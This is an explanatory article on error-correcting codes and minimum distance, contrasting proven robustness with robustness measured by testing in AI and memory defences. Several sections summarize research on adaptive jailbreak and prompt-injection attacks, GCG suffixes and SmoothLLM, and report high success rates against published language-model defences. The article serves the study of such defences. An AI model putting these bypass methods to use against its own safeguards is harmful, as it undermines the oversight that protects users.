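# What Error-Correcting Codes Can and Cannot Guarantee Against Unknown Attacks

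## Error-correcting codes and minimum distance

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to data so that a reader can recover the original after part of the encoded data has changed. Such codes let compact discs play despite scratches, and spacecraft depend on them to avoid having to resend images. Two mathematicians at Bell Telephone Laboratories laid the foundations. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out how much information can get through a channel with random noise. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, showed how to build codes that correct every small error, wherever it occurs.

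Engineers designed error-correcting codes for accidental errors, such as those caused by failing relays or static on a line. Security researchers now also use them to defend AI systems against deliberate damage. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) stores a neural network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in coded form, so that an attacker who tampers with the memory must flip several bits where one was often enough before. These codes are attractive because a theorem guarantees their protection as long as the attacker changes few enough bits, no matter how the attacker chooses them. The proof takes only a few lines once some terms are defined.

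### Codewords and the distance between them

A code of length n is a set of strings, called codewords, each made of n symbols from a finite alphabet. The symbols may be bits, letters, or the numbers that different machines report. A sender turns a message of k symbols into a codeword, then transmits or stores it. The receiver gets n symbols back, some of them perhaps wrong, and runs a decoder, which maps any string of length n to a message. If the alphabet has q symbols, there are qᵏ messages but qⁿ strings of length n. So when n exceeds k, some strings are not codewords, and a receiver who gets one of them knows that at least one symbol is wrong. The ratio k/n, called the rate, is the number of message symbols per transmitted symbol. At a rate of 1/2, a sender transmits two symbols for every symbol of message.

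The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. The strings 10110 and 11100 differ in their second and fourth positions, so their distance is 2. The minimum distance of a code, written d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two different codewords.

Hamming distance counts the positions where symbols differ, not how much they differ, so the number of errors depends on the choice of symbol. If the first and third of six bits are wrong, that is two errors when each symbol is a single bit, but only one when each symbol is a group of three consecutive bits (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, *Essential Coding Theory*, 2026).

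### Why distance corrects errors

A code corrects t errors if a single decoder recovers every message after any change to at most t symbols of its codeword. The decoder is fixed first and must handle all such changes, including any that someone devises after studying it.

A code with minimum distance d corrects t errors whenever d is at least 2t + 1. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that the Hamming distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. This holds because wherever x and z differ, y can agree with at most one of them, so that position adds at least one to the sum.

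Write Δ(x, y) for the Hamming distance between x and y. Suppose the sender transmits the codeword c, and a string y arrives with at most t symbols changed, so that Δ(c, y) ≤ t. Let c′ be any other codeword. Then

2t + 1 ≤ d ≤ Δ(c, c′) ≤ Δ(c, y) + Δ(y, c′) ≤ t + Δ(y, c′).

Subtracting t from both ends gives Δ(y, c′) ≥ t + 1. The right codeword is at most t changes away from y and every other codeword is at least t + 1 away, so a decoder that returns the nearest codeword always returns the right one.

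The condition d ≥ 2t + 1 is also necessary. If two codewords differ in only 2t positions, changing t of those positions in one codeword to match the other produces a string at distance t from both, and no decoder can tell which codeword it came from. So the largest number of errors that a code always corrects, its correction radius, is t = (d − 1)/2, rounded down. Hamming described this geometrically. The binary strings of length n are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and when the condition holds, spheres of radius t around the codewords do not overlap.

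The proof does not bound the decoder's running time. The obvious method compares y with every codeword, and a code for 100-bit messages has 2¹⁰⁰ codewords. Much of coding theory is a search for codes whose structure allows faster decoding.

If a code has minimum distance d, fewer than d changes can never turn one codeword into another, so a reader who only checks whether the string is a codeword notices any damage of up to d − 1 symbols. The code can also fill in up to d − 1 erasures, which are losses at known positions, such as a torn-out page or a machine that sends no report. Two different codewords differ in at least d positions, so they can't both match all the surviving symbols.

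When errors and erasures occur together, Guruswami and colleagues give the condition for correcting e errors and s erasures as 2e + s < d. Deleting the s erased positions from every codeword leaves words that still differ from each other in at least d − s places, which is enough to correct e errors if 2e < d − s. An error uses up twice as much distance as an erasure because the decoder has to work out where the error is.

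### Repeating a bit five times

The simplest example repeats a single bit five times. It has n = 5, k = 1 and two codewords, 00000 and 11111, which differ in all five positions. So d = 5 and t = 2, and a majority vote finds the nearest codeword.

If 1 is sent as 11111 and someone flips the first and fourth bits, the decoder receives 01101 and returns 1, because three of the five bits are ones. It also returns 1 for the other nine ways to flip two bits. But if the last bit is flipped as well, the decoder receives 01100 and returns 0, with no sign that anything went wrong. This is called a miscorrection, which means the decoder has changed a damaged codeword into the wrong one.

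Erasures do less harm than flipped bits. If four of the five bits are erased and the remaining bit is a 1, the answer is still 1. If two bits are erased and one of the other three is flipped, two ones still outvote one zero, consistent with the formula (2 × 1 + 2 < 5). If a third bit is erased as well, the vote can be tied.

A reader who used this code only for detection would have rejected 01100, since it is neither 00000 nor 11111, but would also have rejected 01101, which a majority vote repairs correctly. The reader has to choose between detection and correction before any errors occur, because a string such as 01100 looks the same whether it is 00000 with two errors or 11111 with three. Correcting more errors means detecting fewer, and Hamming lists the options at distance 5: correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or correct none and detect up to four.

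### Seven bits for four

Sending five symbols for every message bit is very inefficient. Even a distance of 3 requires twelve bits for a four-bit message if the sender repeats each bit three times. Hamming's best-known code achieves the same distance with seven bits, and it is called the (7,4) code because n = 7 and k = 4.

Number the positions from 1 to 7. The message goes into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the sender fills positions 1, 2 and 4 so that three groups of positions each contain an even number of ones:

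- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

We can see that d is 3 by comparing two different codewords. If their messages differ in one bit, at least two check bits also differ, because at least two checks cover each message bit. If the messages differ in two bits, at least one check bit also differs, because no two message bits fall under the same set of checks, so some check covers only one of the two. If the messages differ in three or more bits, those bits alone give a distance of at least 3.

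The checks are labeled 1, 2 and 4 so that each position's number is the sum of the labels of the checks that cover it. For example, checks 1 and 4 cover position 5, and checks 2 and 4 cover position 6. If a single bit flips, the reader can find its position by adding the labels of the checks that fail.

Hamming's own example is the number 12, or 1100 in binary, whose codeword is 0111100. If position 5 is flipped, the word becomes 0111000. Checks 1 and 4 each cover a single one and fail, while check 2 covers two and passes. The labels of the failed checks add up to 5, so the decoder flips position 5 back and recovers the 12.

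Flipping positions 5 and 6 of the same codeword gives 0111010. Check 1 counts a single one and fails, check 2 counts three and fails, and check 4 counts two and passes. The labels of the failed checks add up to 3, so the decoder flips position 3, which was correct. The result is 0101010, the valid codeword for the number 2, so every check passes even though the word now has three errors instead of two.

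All 21 ways of flipping two bits end in a miscorrection. The code has 16 codewords, and each has seven neighbours one flip away. That makes 16 × 8 = 128 strings, which is all 2⁷ strings of seven bits. Every string is therefore either a codeword or one flip from exactly one codeword. Coding theorists call such a code perfect. The name is a little misleading for anyone worried about sabotage, because the decoder never reports a string as uncorrectable, even when two flips have led it to the wrong codeword.

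An attacker can also choose which wrong codeword the decoder produces. Each codeword of the (7,4) code has seven others at distance 3, and three different pairs of flips lead to each of them. Someone who knows that the memory holds 12 can pick one of seven wrong numbers and make two of the three necessary changes, and the decoder will make the third. In any code whose decoder corrects t errors, turning a codeword into a neighbour at distance d takes only d − t changes, because the decoder makes the other t.

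### One more parity bit

Hamming's remedy is to add an eighth bit that gives the whole string an even number of ones. Two 7-bit codewords at distance 3 differ in an odd number of places, so one has an even number of ones and the other an odd number. Their eighth bits therefore differ, which raises the minimum distance from 3 to 4.

A code with distance 4 still corrects only one error, but it can also detect two. A single flip always makes the total number of ones odd. A double flip leaves the total even but makes at least one of the other checks fail, in which case the decoder reports damage and repairs nothing. In the example, the codeword for 12 becomes 01111000. Flips in positions 5 and 6 change it to 01110100. The total is still even and the labels of the failed checks still add up to 3, so the decoder stops. This arrangement is usually called SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error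 detection.

Three flips cause the decoder to make a wrong correction. Flipping positions 3, 5 and 6 of the same codeword gives 01010100. Checks 1, 2 and 4 all pass, but the total number of 1s is odd, just as it would be if only the eighth bit were wrong. The decoder therefore flips that bit and returns 2 again.

Error-correcting computer memory uses a larger version of this design. Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, who went on to attack such memory, report in *Exploiting Correcting Codes* that the standard layout stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. This fits Hamming's scheme: seven check bits can distinguish up to 127 positions, more than enough for the 64 data bits and the seven check bits themselves, and the eighth bit is the overall parity. A greater distance would take more check bits, and theorems cap how large d can be for a given n and k.

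### Random errors and chosen errors

Shannon's 1948 paper includes the seven-bit code and credits it to Hamming, whose own paper came out two years later. But the two men were asking different questions.

Shannon treats noise as a "chance variable" with known probabilities and asks how fast information can travel if the receiver tolerates a tiny rate of failure. Every such channel has a maximum information rate, called its capacity. A line that carries 1,000 bits a second and flips one in a hundred at random has a capacity of about 919 bits a second. Shannon proved that below capacity there are codes whose failures are as rare as desired. But this failure rate is an average over the noise. A code can rarely fail on average and still contain two codewords that differ in only a few positions, provided that random noise seldom hits just those positions.

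Hamming's guarantee covers every pattern of errors up to the stated size, however unlikely. Guruswami and colleagues call this the "Adversarial Noise Model", although Hamming's paper alludes to an adversary only in a passing mention of "jamming". Failures in a pair of relay computers prompted his work. The two machines had 8,900 relays between them, of which two or three failed on a typical day. The computers ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a detected error often stopped the calculation.

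Repetition codes show how much the two standards differ. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, considers a channel that flips each bit with probability 0.1. Sending three copies of a bit reduces the error rate to about 3 per cent, five copies reduce it to below 1 per cent by the same formula, and about sixty reduce it to one in 10¹⁵. With sixty-one copies, six are flipped on average, so chance almost never produces the 31 flips needed to make the majority vote wrong, but an attacker who can make 31 flips succeeds every time.

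Whether a code can correct errors depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. If a sender repeats each of four bits three times, the receiver can still recover the message after four errors, provided each falls in a different group of three. Two errors in the same group are enough to corrupt the message, and an attacker will put them there. Only a guarantee like Hamming's, which holds wherever the errors fall, covers such an attacker.

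It does so only if the number of errors stays within t. No code can correct an unlimited number of errors, so someone has to set the limit. Hamming used probability to make a closely related decision, how long a block to protect with a single parity bit. If each digit goes wrong with some small probability p, a block of 1/p digits has exactly two errors about 18 per cent of the time, and the parity bit misses them, so a sensible engineer keeps blocks much shorter than that. Bell's engineers could measure p for relays. An attacker's changes have no such fixed probability, and an attacker will make two changes in one block if that is what it takes to get past the parity check.

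## Robustness measured by testing and robustness that is proved

Engineers usually judge a defence by attacking it themselves and counting how often they succeed. This measures empirical robustness. Certified robustness requires a proof that no attack in a stated class can succeed. Hamming's guarantee for small numbers of errors is an example.

### Two definitions

Let f be the defended system and f(x) its output for an undamaged input x. An attack a is any procedure that turns x into an altered input a(x). A tester chooses a list A of attacks and a set T of inputs. The system is empirically robust on that list and those inputs if

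for every a in A and every x in T: f(a(x)) = f(x).

The system has certified robustness of radius t at the input x if someone can prove that

for every x′ with Δ(x, x′) ≤ t: f(x′) = f(x).

For a code, f is the decoder, x is a codeword and Δ is the Hamming distance. Other systems need other measures of distance. The definition of certified robustness refers only to altered inputs, not to particular attacks. Empirical robustness depends on which attacks the tester thought to list. Few defences stop every attack on a list, so testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through.

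Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, give a similar pair of definitions for AI models that read computer programs. They measure distance by the number of variable and function names an attacker has altered. Their formula for empirical robustness covers every possible adversarial example (an input altered to make a model err), which is more than any test could check, but they add that empirical results put no bound on future attacks. The certified radius of their own method averages 1.63 names.

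### What a million random trials miss

Suppose a memory chip stores 127-bit words and its decoder should correct any five errors, but a bug makes it fail on exactly one of the 254,231,775 possible five-error patterns. An attacker who has read the decoder's source code needs only one try to trigger the failure. A tester who flips five random bits a million times has about a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting it, and will otherwise report a perfect score.

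Even if every trial succeeds, there may be many more than one fatal pattern. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if n independent random trials all succeed, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million successful trials, that limit is three in a million, which would still allow about 760 fatal patterns.

A computer could try all 254 million five-error patterns, and the test would then be a proof. For the (7,4) code, it would need to try only 128 received strings. But exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible. The same 127 bits have about 209 trillion ten-error patterns. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ variants in which no colour value changes by more than one step, a number with more than 71,000 digits. If a code has minimum distance 11, the triangle inequality proves, without any testing, that a decoder free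 of bugs corrects every five-error pattern.

A test that finds a failure proves that the system can fail, whatever the arguments for its design. Tests also measure failure rates under random faults. A rate such as three in a million is useful to an engineer when the faults come from stray radiation, which causes errors at random. An attacker, however, searches for the errors that defeat the system. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) put it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none.

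### Published defences under adaptive attack

Attackers of neural networks usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel so that the model's error grows fastest. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven had only made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attacks could not find them. Using approximate gradients, the team defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set for an attacker. The most robust remaining defence, a network trained on adversarial examples, still classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly.

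Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that nearly all new defences now came with such tests. They picked thirteen defences, one of which used error-correcting codes to label its classes, and defeated them all. They needed no new techniques, but no single strategy worked against every defence, which makes it hard to turn adaptive attacks into a standard checklist.

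Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. Some defences add warnings to the prompt and others train the model on known attacks. The rest use a separate model as a filter or rely on a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. The team attacked with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants, and assumed that an attacker has plenty of computing power.

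Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For one defence, the rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent on the same benchmark when the attack was adaptive. The most resistant of the filters still let through 71 per cent of attacks. Against one hidden check, the automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with it. On a selected subset of cases, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. The team used different benchmarks for different defences, so these figures cannot be used to rank them. The team argues that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

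Some defences do survive. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked the model's answers before users saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is a good record, but the 3/n rule does not apply to it. The rule holds only when the tests are drawn at random from whatever the system will face later, and these attacks all came from one program.

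### Distance designed in, and distance estimated with noise

Proofs avoid this cycle of attack and repair only if their premises hold, and those premises differ considerably between kinds of proof. A proof from code distance assumes only that at most t symbols change and that the decoder works as specified. The designer calculates the distance d from the code itself, before any message arrives, and it applies to every codeword. The guarantee does not depend on chance or on the attacker's computing power.

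Image classifiers have no such number, because nobody spaced the photographs of cats and dogs apart in advance. Researchers can certify them anyway, one image at a time, with a method called randomized smoothing. The first guarantees for it were smaller than they needed to be, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. The method adds such noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value and asks an existing classifier for its answer. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer under the noise. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the image smaller than

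R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here the size of a change is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers that give the top answer with probability p around the original image. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, that probability falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for that classifier, it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as |δ|, the length of the shift, is less than R. The result can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier, because for any shift longer than R, some classifier with the same p changes its answer. Similarly, a code with d below 2t + 1 always has some pattern of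 t errors that it can't correct.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They accept a chance of at most 0.1 per cent that the radius they report is too large. That chance comes from the defender's random noise, so an attacker who can't predict the noise can't exploit it. Sampling also limits the radius they can certify to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

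This method takes a lot of computing and certifies only a small radius. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, put the time for 50,000 images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 49 per cent of images at radius 0.5 and on 12 per cent at radius 3. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255. Changing a hundred values from black to white takes a radius of 10, so even a small sticker is far outside the guarantee. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people can't see, and no current defence satisfactorily combines proof, scale and practical robustness.

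Park and colleagues reduce the computation by training a second network to predict p in a single step, with a safety margin set using a sample of ordinary images. But their proof then also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as that sample, and an attacker who supplies the inputs has no reason to keep to that distribution.

### Proofs that rest on hard problems

Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that they believe no feasible amount of computing can solve. Nasr and colleagues point out that such security definitions cover all attackers within a computational limit, such as those whose computing time grows only polynomially. The proof therefore covers methods nobody has thought of yet. Some proposals for watermarking AI-generated text rely on such proofs. But the difficulty of the problem is usually a conjecture,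 and the evidence for it is again empirical, because it comes from many capable people trying to solve the problem and failing.

In 2026 AI systems weakened some of that evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, that uses fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical flaws in cryptography now used online. These flaws, the companies write, "have always existed". The cryptography had passed every test until then. A similar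 discovery could not reduce the minimum distance of a code, because the distances between its codewords are fixed.

### When the premise is a measurement

Some theorems about AI defences start from a premise that researchers got by measuring known attacks. For example, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks add a suffix of strange-looking characters to a forbidden request. Suffixes from a well-known attack called GCG succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the language model Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama2. But when the researchers randomly changed 10 per cent of the characters in each suffix, success fell below 1 per cent for some types of change. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of each prompt, randomly alters some of the characters in each, and runs them all through the model. It then checks whether each answer shows a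 jailbreak, takes the majority result, and returns one of the answers that match it.

For their proof, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k characters of the suffix have changed and works otherwise. The probability α that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model is then the probability that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix. The defence holds if at least half of the N copies fail to jailbreak the model, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that.

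If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy, an average of ten changes land in the suffix, and at least six do 97.8 per cent of the time. If k is 6, α is 0.978, and the chance that jailbroken responses form a majority among ten copies is less than one in ten million.

A code's designer chooses d, but the defender cannot choose k, because k is a property of the suffix and the attacker writes the suffix. If an attacker finds a suffix that survives random changes so well that only 40 per cent of the altered copies resist it, a vote among ten copies protects the model just 37 per cent of the time, and a vote among fifty only about 10 per cent of the time. Extra copies help the defender only while α is above one half. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying", and they tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no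 better than the original. That result is useful evidence about GCG, but the theorem's guarantee covers a new suffix only if the assumption holds for that suffix too.

The k-unstable assumption does not quite hold even for known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured success rates on Vicuna and Llama2 for GCG and for PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request in ordinary language. Success declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some k. For GCG on Llama2, one fitted curve was 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never falls below 1.3 per cent. They therefore replace the assumption with "(k, ε)-unstable", meaning that after at least k changes, the jailbreak still succeeds with probability at most ε. On that curve, an ε of 5 per cent requires k = 6. In the example above, this makes α at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93,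 and ten copies still give over 99.99 per cent protection.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe the original assumption as "overly conservative", which seems only half right, because it is conservative about small changes, which it treats as useless to the defender, but optimistic about large ones, which it treats as certain to work. Their own version fits the data better, but they get ε from attacks already run, and they warn that the fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks or models. The binomial calculation is sound, but it certifies protection only against attacks that resemble the ones already run.

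### What only tests can check

A theorem applies to a model of a system, and the system that is built may differ from the model. Suppose a programmer implements the (7,4) code but swaps the labels of checks 1 and 2. The theorem about the code remains true. But when position 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the decoder adds 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 4, so it flips position 6 instead of correcting position 5. A tester who flips each of the seven bits in turn finds this mistake at once. Tests run on the real hardware and software, including parts that the model omits.

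Checking the proof by computer does not remove the problem. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that machine-checked proofs are still "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement". Human experts often have to decide whether the statement is the right one.

Proof and testing can also cover different parts of the same system. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a design with a proof that untrusted text can never authorize an action. Tests measured whether such text can distract the model in other ways, and the defence stopped 94 per cent of a fixed set of injected instructions. Adaptive attackers then tried twelve times to authorize an action and failed each time. Some of their other attacks changed the task or the format, so that the model produced a translation or a haiku instead of what the user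 wanted. Twelve failed attempts would be weak evidence on their own, but here they mainly help to check that the running system matches the one in the proof.

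## Why minimum distance covers attackers whose methods are unknown

The proof that a code corrects t errors does not mention how the errors came about. A defender who wants to rely on it against an attacker needs five things to be true:

1. The protected object is a codeword of a code whose minimum distance d is known.
2. Everything the attacker does reaches that codeword as changed symbols.
3. At most t symbols change in any one codeword, where t is the code's correction radius.
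4. The decoder works as specified, and the attacker cannot alter it.
5. The decoded data is what the defender actually cares about.

If all five hold, the decoder returns the original data exactly.

### What the proof does not ask about the attacker

The attacker can be any procedure that outputs a string y. It may use the message, the codeword, the decoder's source code, unlimited computing time and techniques that nobody has discovered yet. The proof assumes only that y differs from the codeword in at most t positions. If two attackers produce the same y, the decoder returns the same answer in both cases.

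For a small code, we can list every change an attacker could make within the error limit. The (7,4) code corrects one error, so the attacker can leave the codeword alone or flip one of its seven bits, which gives eight possible results. The decoder corrects all eight, whether the cause is a failing relay, a student or an AI system far more capable than today's.

The defender therefore doesn't need to keep anything secret. Publishing the code, the decoder and even the message adds nothing to that list of eight. By contrast, the hidden check that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed more often once the attacker knew how it worked.

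Codes designed for one kind of noise don't have this breadth. For example, codes that come close to Shannon's capacity when bits flip independently "fail miserably" when the errors arrive in long bursts (Guruswami and Smith, *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, 2010). Bursts are common in practice (*On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels*, 2019), so these codes can fail even without an attacker.

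Assuming so little about the attacker lowers the achievable rate. If an attacker can change a quarter of the bits in a binary code, the best achievable rate falls to zero as the code gets longer, whereas a channel that flips a quarter of the bits at random still has a capacity of about 0.19. According to Guruswami and Smith, a secret shared by the sender and receiver can recover nearly all of this loss, but the guarantee then depends on keeping the secret.

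### Finding out the distance

The first premise can be hard to check, even though d depends only on the code. Most practical codes are linear, which means that any two codewords add up (bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0) to another codeword. The minimum distance of a linear code is the smallest number of ones in any codeword other than the all-zero one. The (7,4) code has 15 of those to check, while a code with 92 message bits has about 5 × 10²⁷.

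There is probably no fast method that computes the minimum distance d of every code. Vardy (1997), in *The intractability of computing the minimum distance of a code*, proved that the problem is NP-hard for binary linear codes, confirming a 1978 conjecture. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Even approximating d is hard. Dumer, Micciancio and Sudan (2003), in *Hardness of approximating the minimum distance of a linear code*, showed that no fast randomized method can get within any constant factor of d unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized method too.

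The minimum distance problem can remain hard even when it is restricted to more structured codes. Modern communication systems widely use low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few bits. In a regular LDPC code, every bit belongs to the same number of checks and every check covers the same number of bits. *On the Intractability of the Minimum Distance Problem for Regular LDPC Codes* (Jia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem stays hard for regular LDPC codes when both numbers are at least three.

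A single codeword with few ones proves that d is small, and anyone can verify it quickly. Proving that no such codeword exists is much harder. Suppose a designer picks a code at random, searches for a month for codewords with few ones and finds none. The code probably has a good distance, since most random codes do. But the search is a test of the kind that the previous section described, and an attacker who searches longer may find such a codeword.

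Designers avoid the problem by building codes whose distance they can prove without searching through the codewords. Reed–Solomon codes, used on CDs and hard drives, are an example. The sender treats the k message symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree less than k and transmits its values at n different points. Wherever two different polynomials of this kind agree, their difference is zero, and a nonzero polynomial of degree less than k has at most k − 1 zeros. Two codewords therefore agree in at most k − 1 positions and differ in at least n − k + 1. When 223 message symbols are encoded as 255, the distance is 33 and the code corrects any pattern of up to 16 wrong symbols.

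BCH codes, a related family often used for bits, have a similar proof that d is at least some "designed distance". The true distance may be larger, but a lower bound is enough, because correcting t errors requires only d ≥ 2t + 1. For example, a BCH code with 127 bits, 92 of them carrying data, has a designed distance of 11 and corrects any five errors. *Hard Problems of Algebraic Geometry Codes* notes that the designed distance of a broader family is also easy to obtain from the code's description, even though computing the exact distance is NP-hard.

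Computers can also determine the distance of individual codes that are not too large. *End-to-End Formalization of Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a system that turns "does this code have distance d?" into a logical formula and produces a proof that a computer can check. Its examples are codes for quantum computers, the largest with 144 quantum bits and distance 12. NP-hardness means that no known method is fast for every code, but it doesn't rule out proving the distance of a particular code.

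### Why a prompt has no distance

The defender does not choose the set of possible messages that users can send to a language model. "Send the file to Dan" and "Send the file to Ian" are both reasonable requests that differ by one character. If we call every reasonable prompt a codeword, the minimum distance is 1 and the correction radius is 0. The defender can encode the prompt after it arrives, but this protects it only from later damage in storage or transit, not from what the attacker has already written.

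*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on repairing prompts with a wrapper, which rewrites each prompt before it reaches the model. A defender would like the wrapper to give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. No wrapper can do all three if the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece.

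The proof uses a sequence of safe prompts that approaches a prompt on the edge of the safe region. The wrapper returns each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it also returns the edge prompt unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe.

This conclusion is weak on its own, since the prompt at the edge is only just unsafe. To show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through, Bhatt and colleagues also have to assume that the danger rises steeply near the edge. Continuity is also an idealization, because real prompts are strings of separate characters. The theorem does not cover blocklists, filters on the model's output, or changes to the model's training.

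In their version for finite sets, a wrapper that makes every output safe has to turn some different prompts into the same one, which loses information. The (7,4) decoder also merges strings, mapping eight to each codeword, but it loses no information because the sender only uses the codeword and never the other seven. A defender can't assume that any prompts go unused, because a user might have meant any of them.

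### Damage that bypasses the code

The second premise is that the attack only changes symbols in the codeword. Some attacks do other damage, such as deleting symbols. If someone deletes the first bit of 01010101, the rest move up one place and become 1010101. The seven remaining bits are still correct, but each differs from the bit the decoder expects in its position. One deletion therefore counts as seven errors, so this kind of damage requires a different measure of distance.

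In other cases the damage happens where no code protects the data. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But the checksum didn't protect data inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The programmers repeatedly passed an operating system's source files through that gateway, and some of them ended up repairing their files by hand from old printed listings.

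The chips that train AI models have the same kind of gap. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with error-correcting memory. They saw about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, in which the chip produced wrong results without warning. The error correction could not help, because the numbers were already wrong when the chip wrote them to memory. About half of the corrupted values had become zero. Only 1 per cent were infinities or "not a number" values, which software commonly checks for. They also report that silent corruption caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3 model.

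An attack may also extract information without changing anything. On some servers, memory takes measurably longer to return a word when it first has to correct a flipped bit. *ECCploit*, by the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, shows that an attacker can use this delay to learn which bits will flip, even though the memory repairs each one.

Such delays have also revealed encryption keys. HQC, an encryption scheme selected as a future standard by the US standards agency NIST, decrypts messages by decoding an error-correcting code. In *A Practicable Timing Attack Against HQC and its Countermeasure*, Wafo-Tapa, Bettaieb and colleagues (2019) found that the decoder's running time depended on how many errors it corrected. This let an attacker recover the secret key in under a minute, with a success rate of about 93 per cent. They proposed a decoder that always takes the same time.

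But Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found two more leaks in a later version that was supposed to run in constant time. Dong and Guo (2026), in *Breaking optimized HQC*, found another that the compiler had introduced while making the program faster, so it did not appear in the source code. None of these attacks had to break the code's guarantee of correct decoding, which does not cover secrecy.

### Five flips on one codeword

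The third premise, the attack budget, is the only one of the five that limits the attacker's strength. It is an empirical claim that no theorem about codes can prove. One can easily state the wrong budget by limiting the total number of changes instead of the number of changes to each codeword.

Suppose a memory holds 10,000 codewords, each able to tolerate four flipped bits, and the defender is sure that no attacker can flip more than 500 bits across the whole memory. That is an average of 0.05 flips per codeword, one-eightieth of what each can tolerate. If the flips landed at random, the chance that at least one codeword would get five or more would be about 1 in 40,000. But an attacker who can choose where the flips land needs only five of them to exceed one codeword's limit.

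The total number of flips still limits how many codewords can fail. The attacker needs at least five flips to make one fail, so at most 100 of the 10,000 can fail. In general, a total of B flips can defeat at most B/(t + 1) codewords, rounded down.

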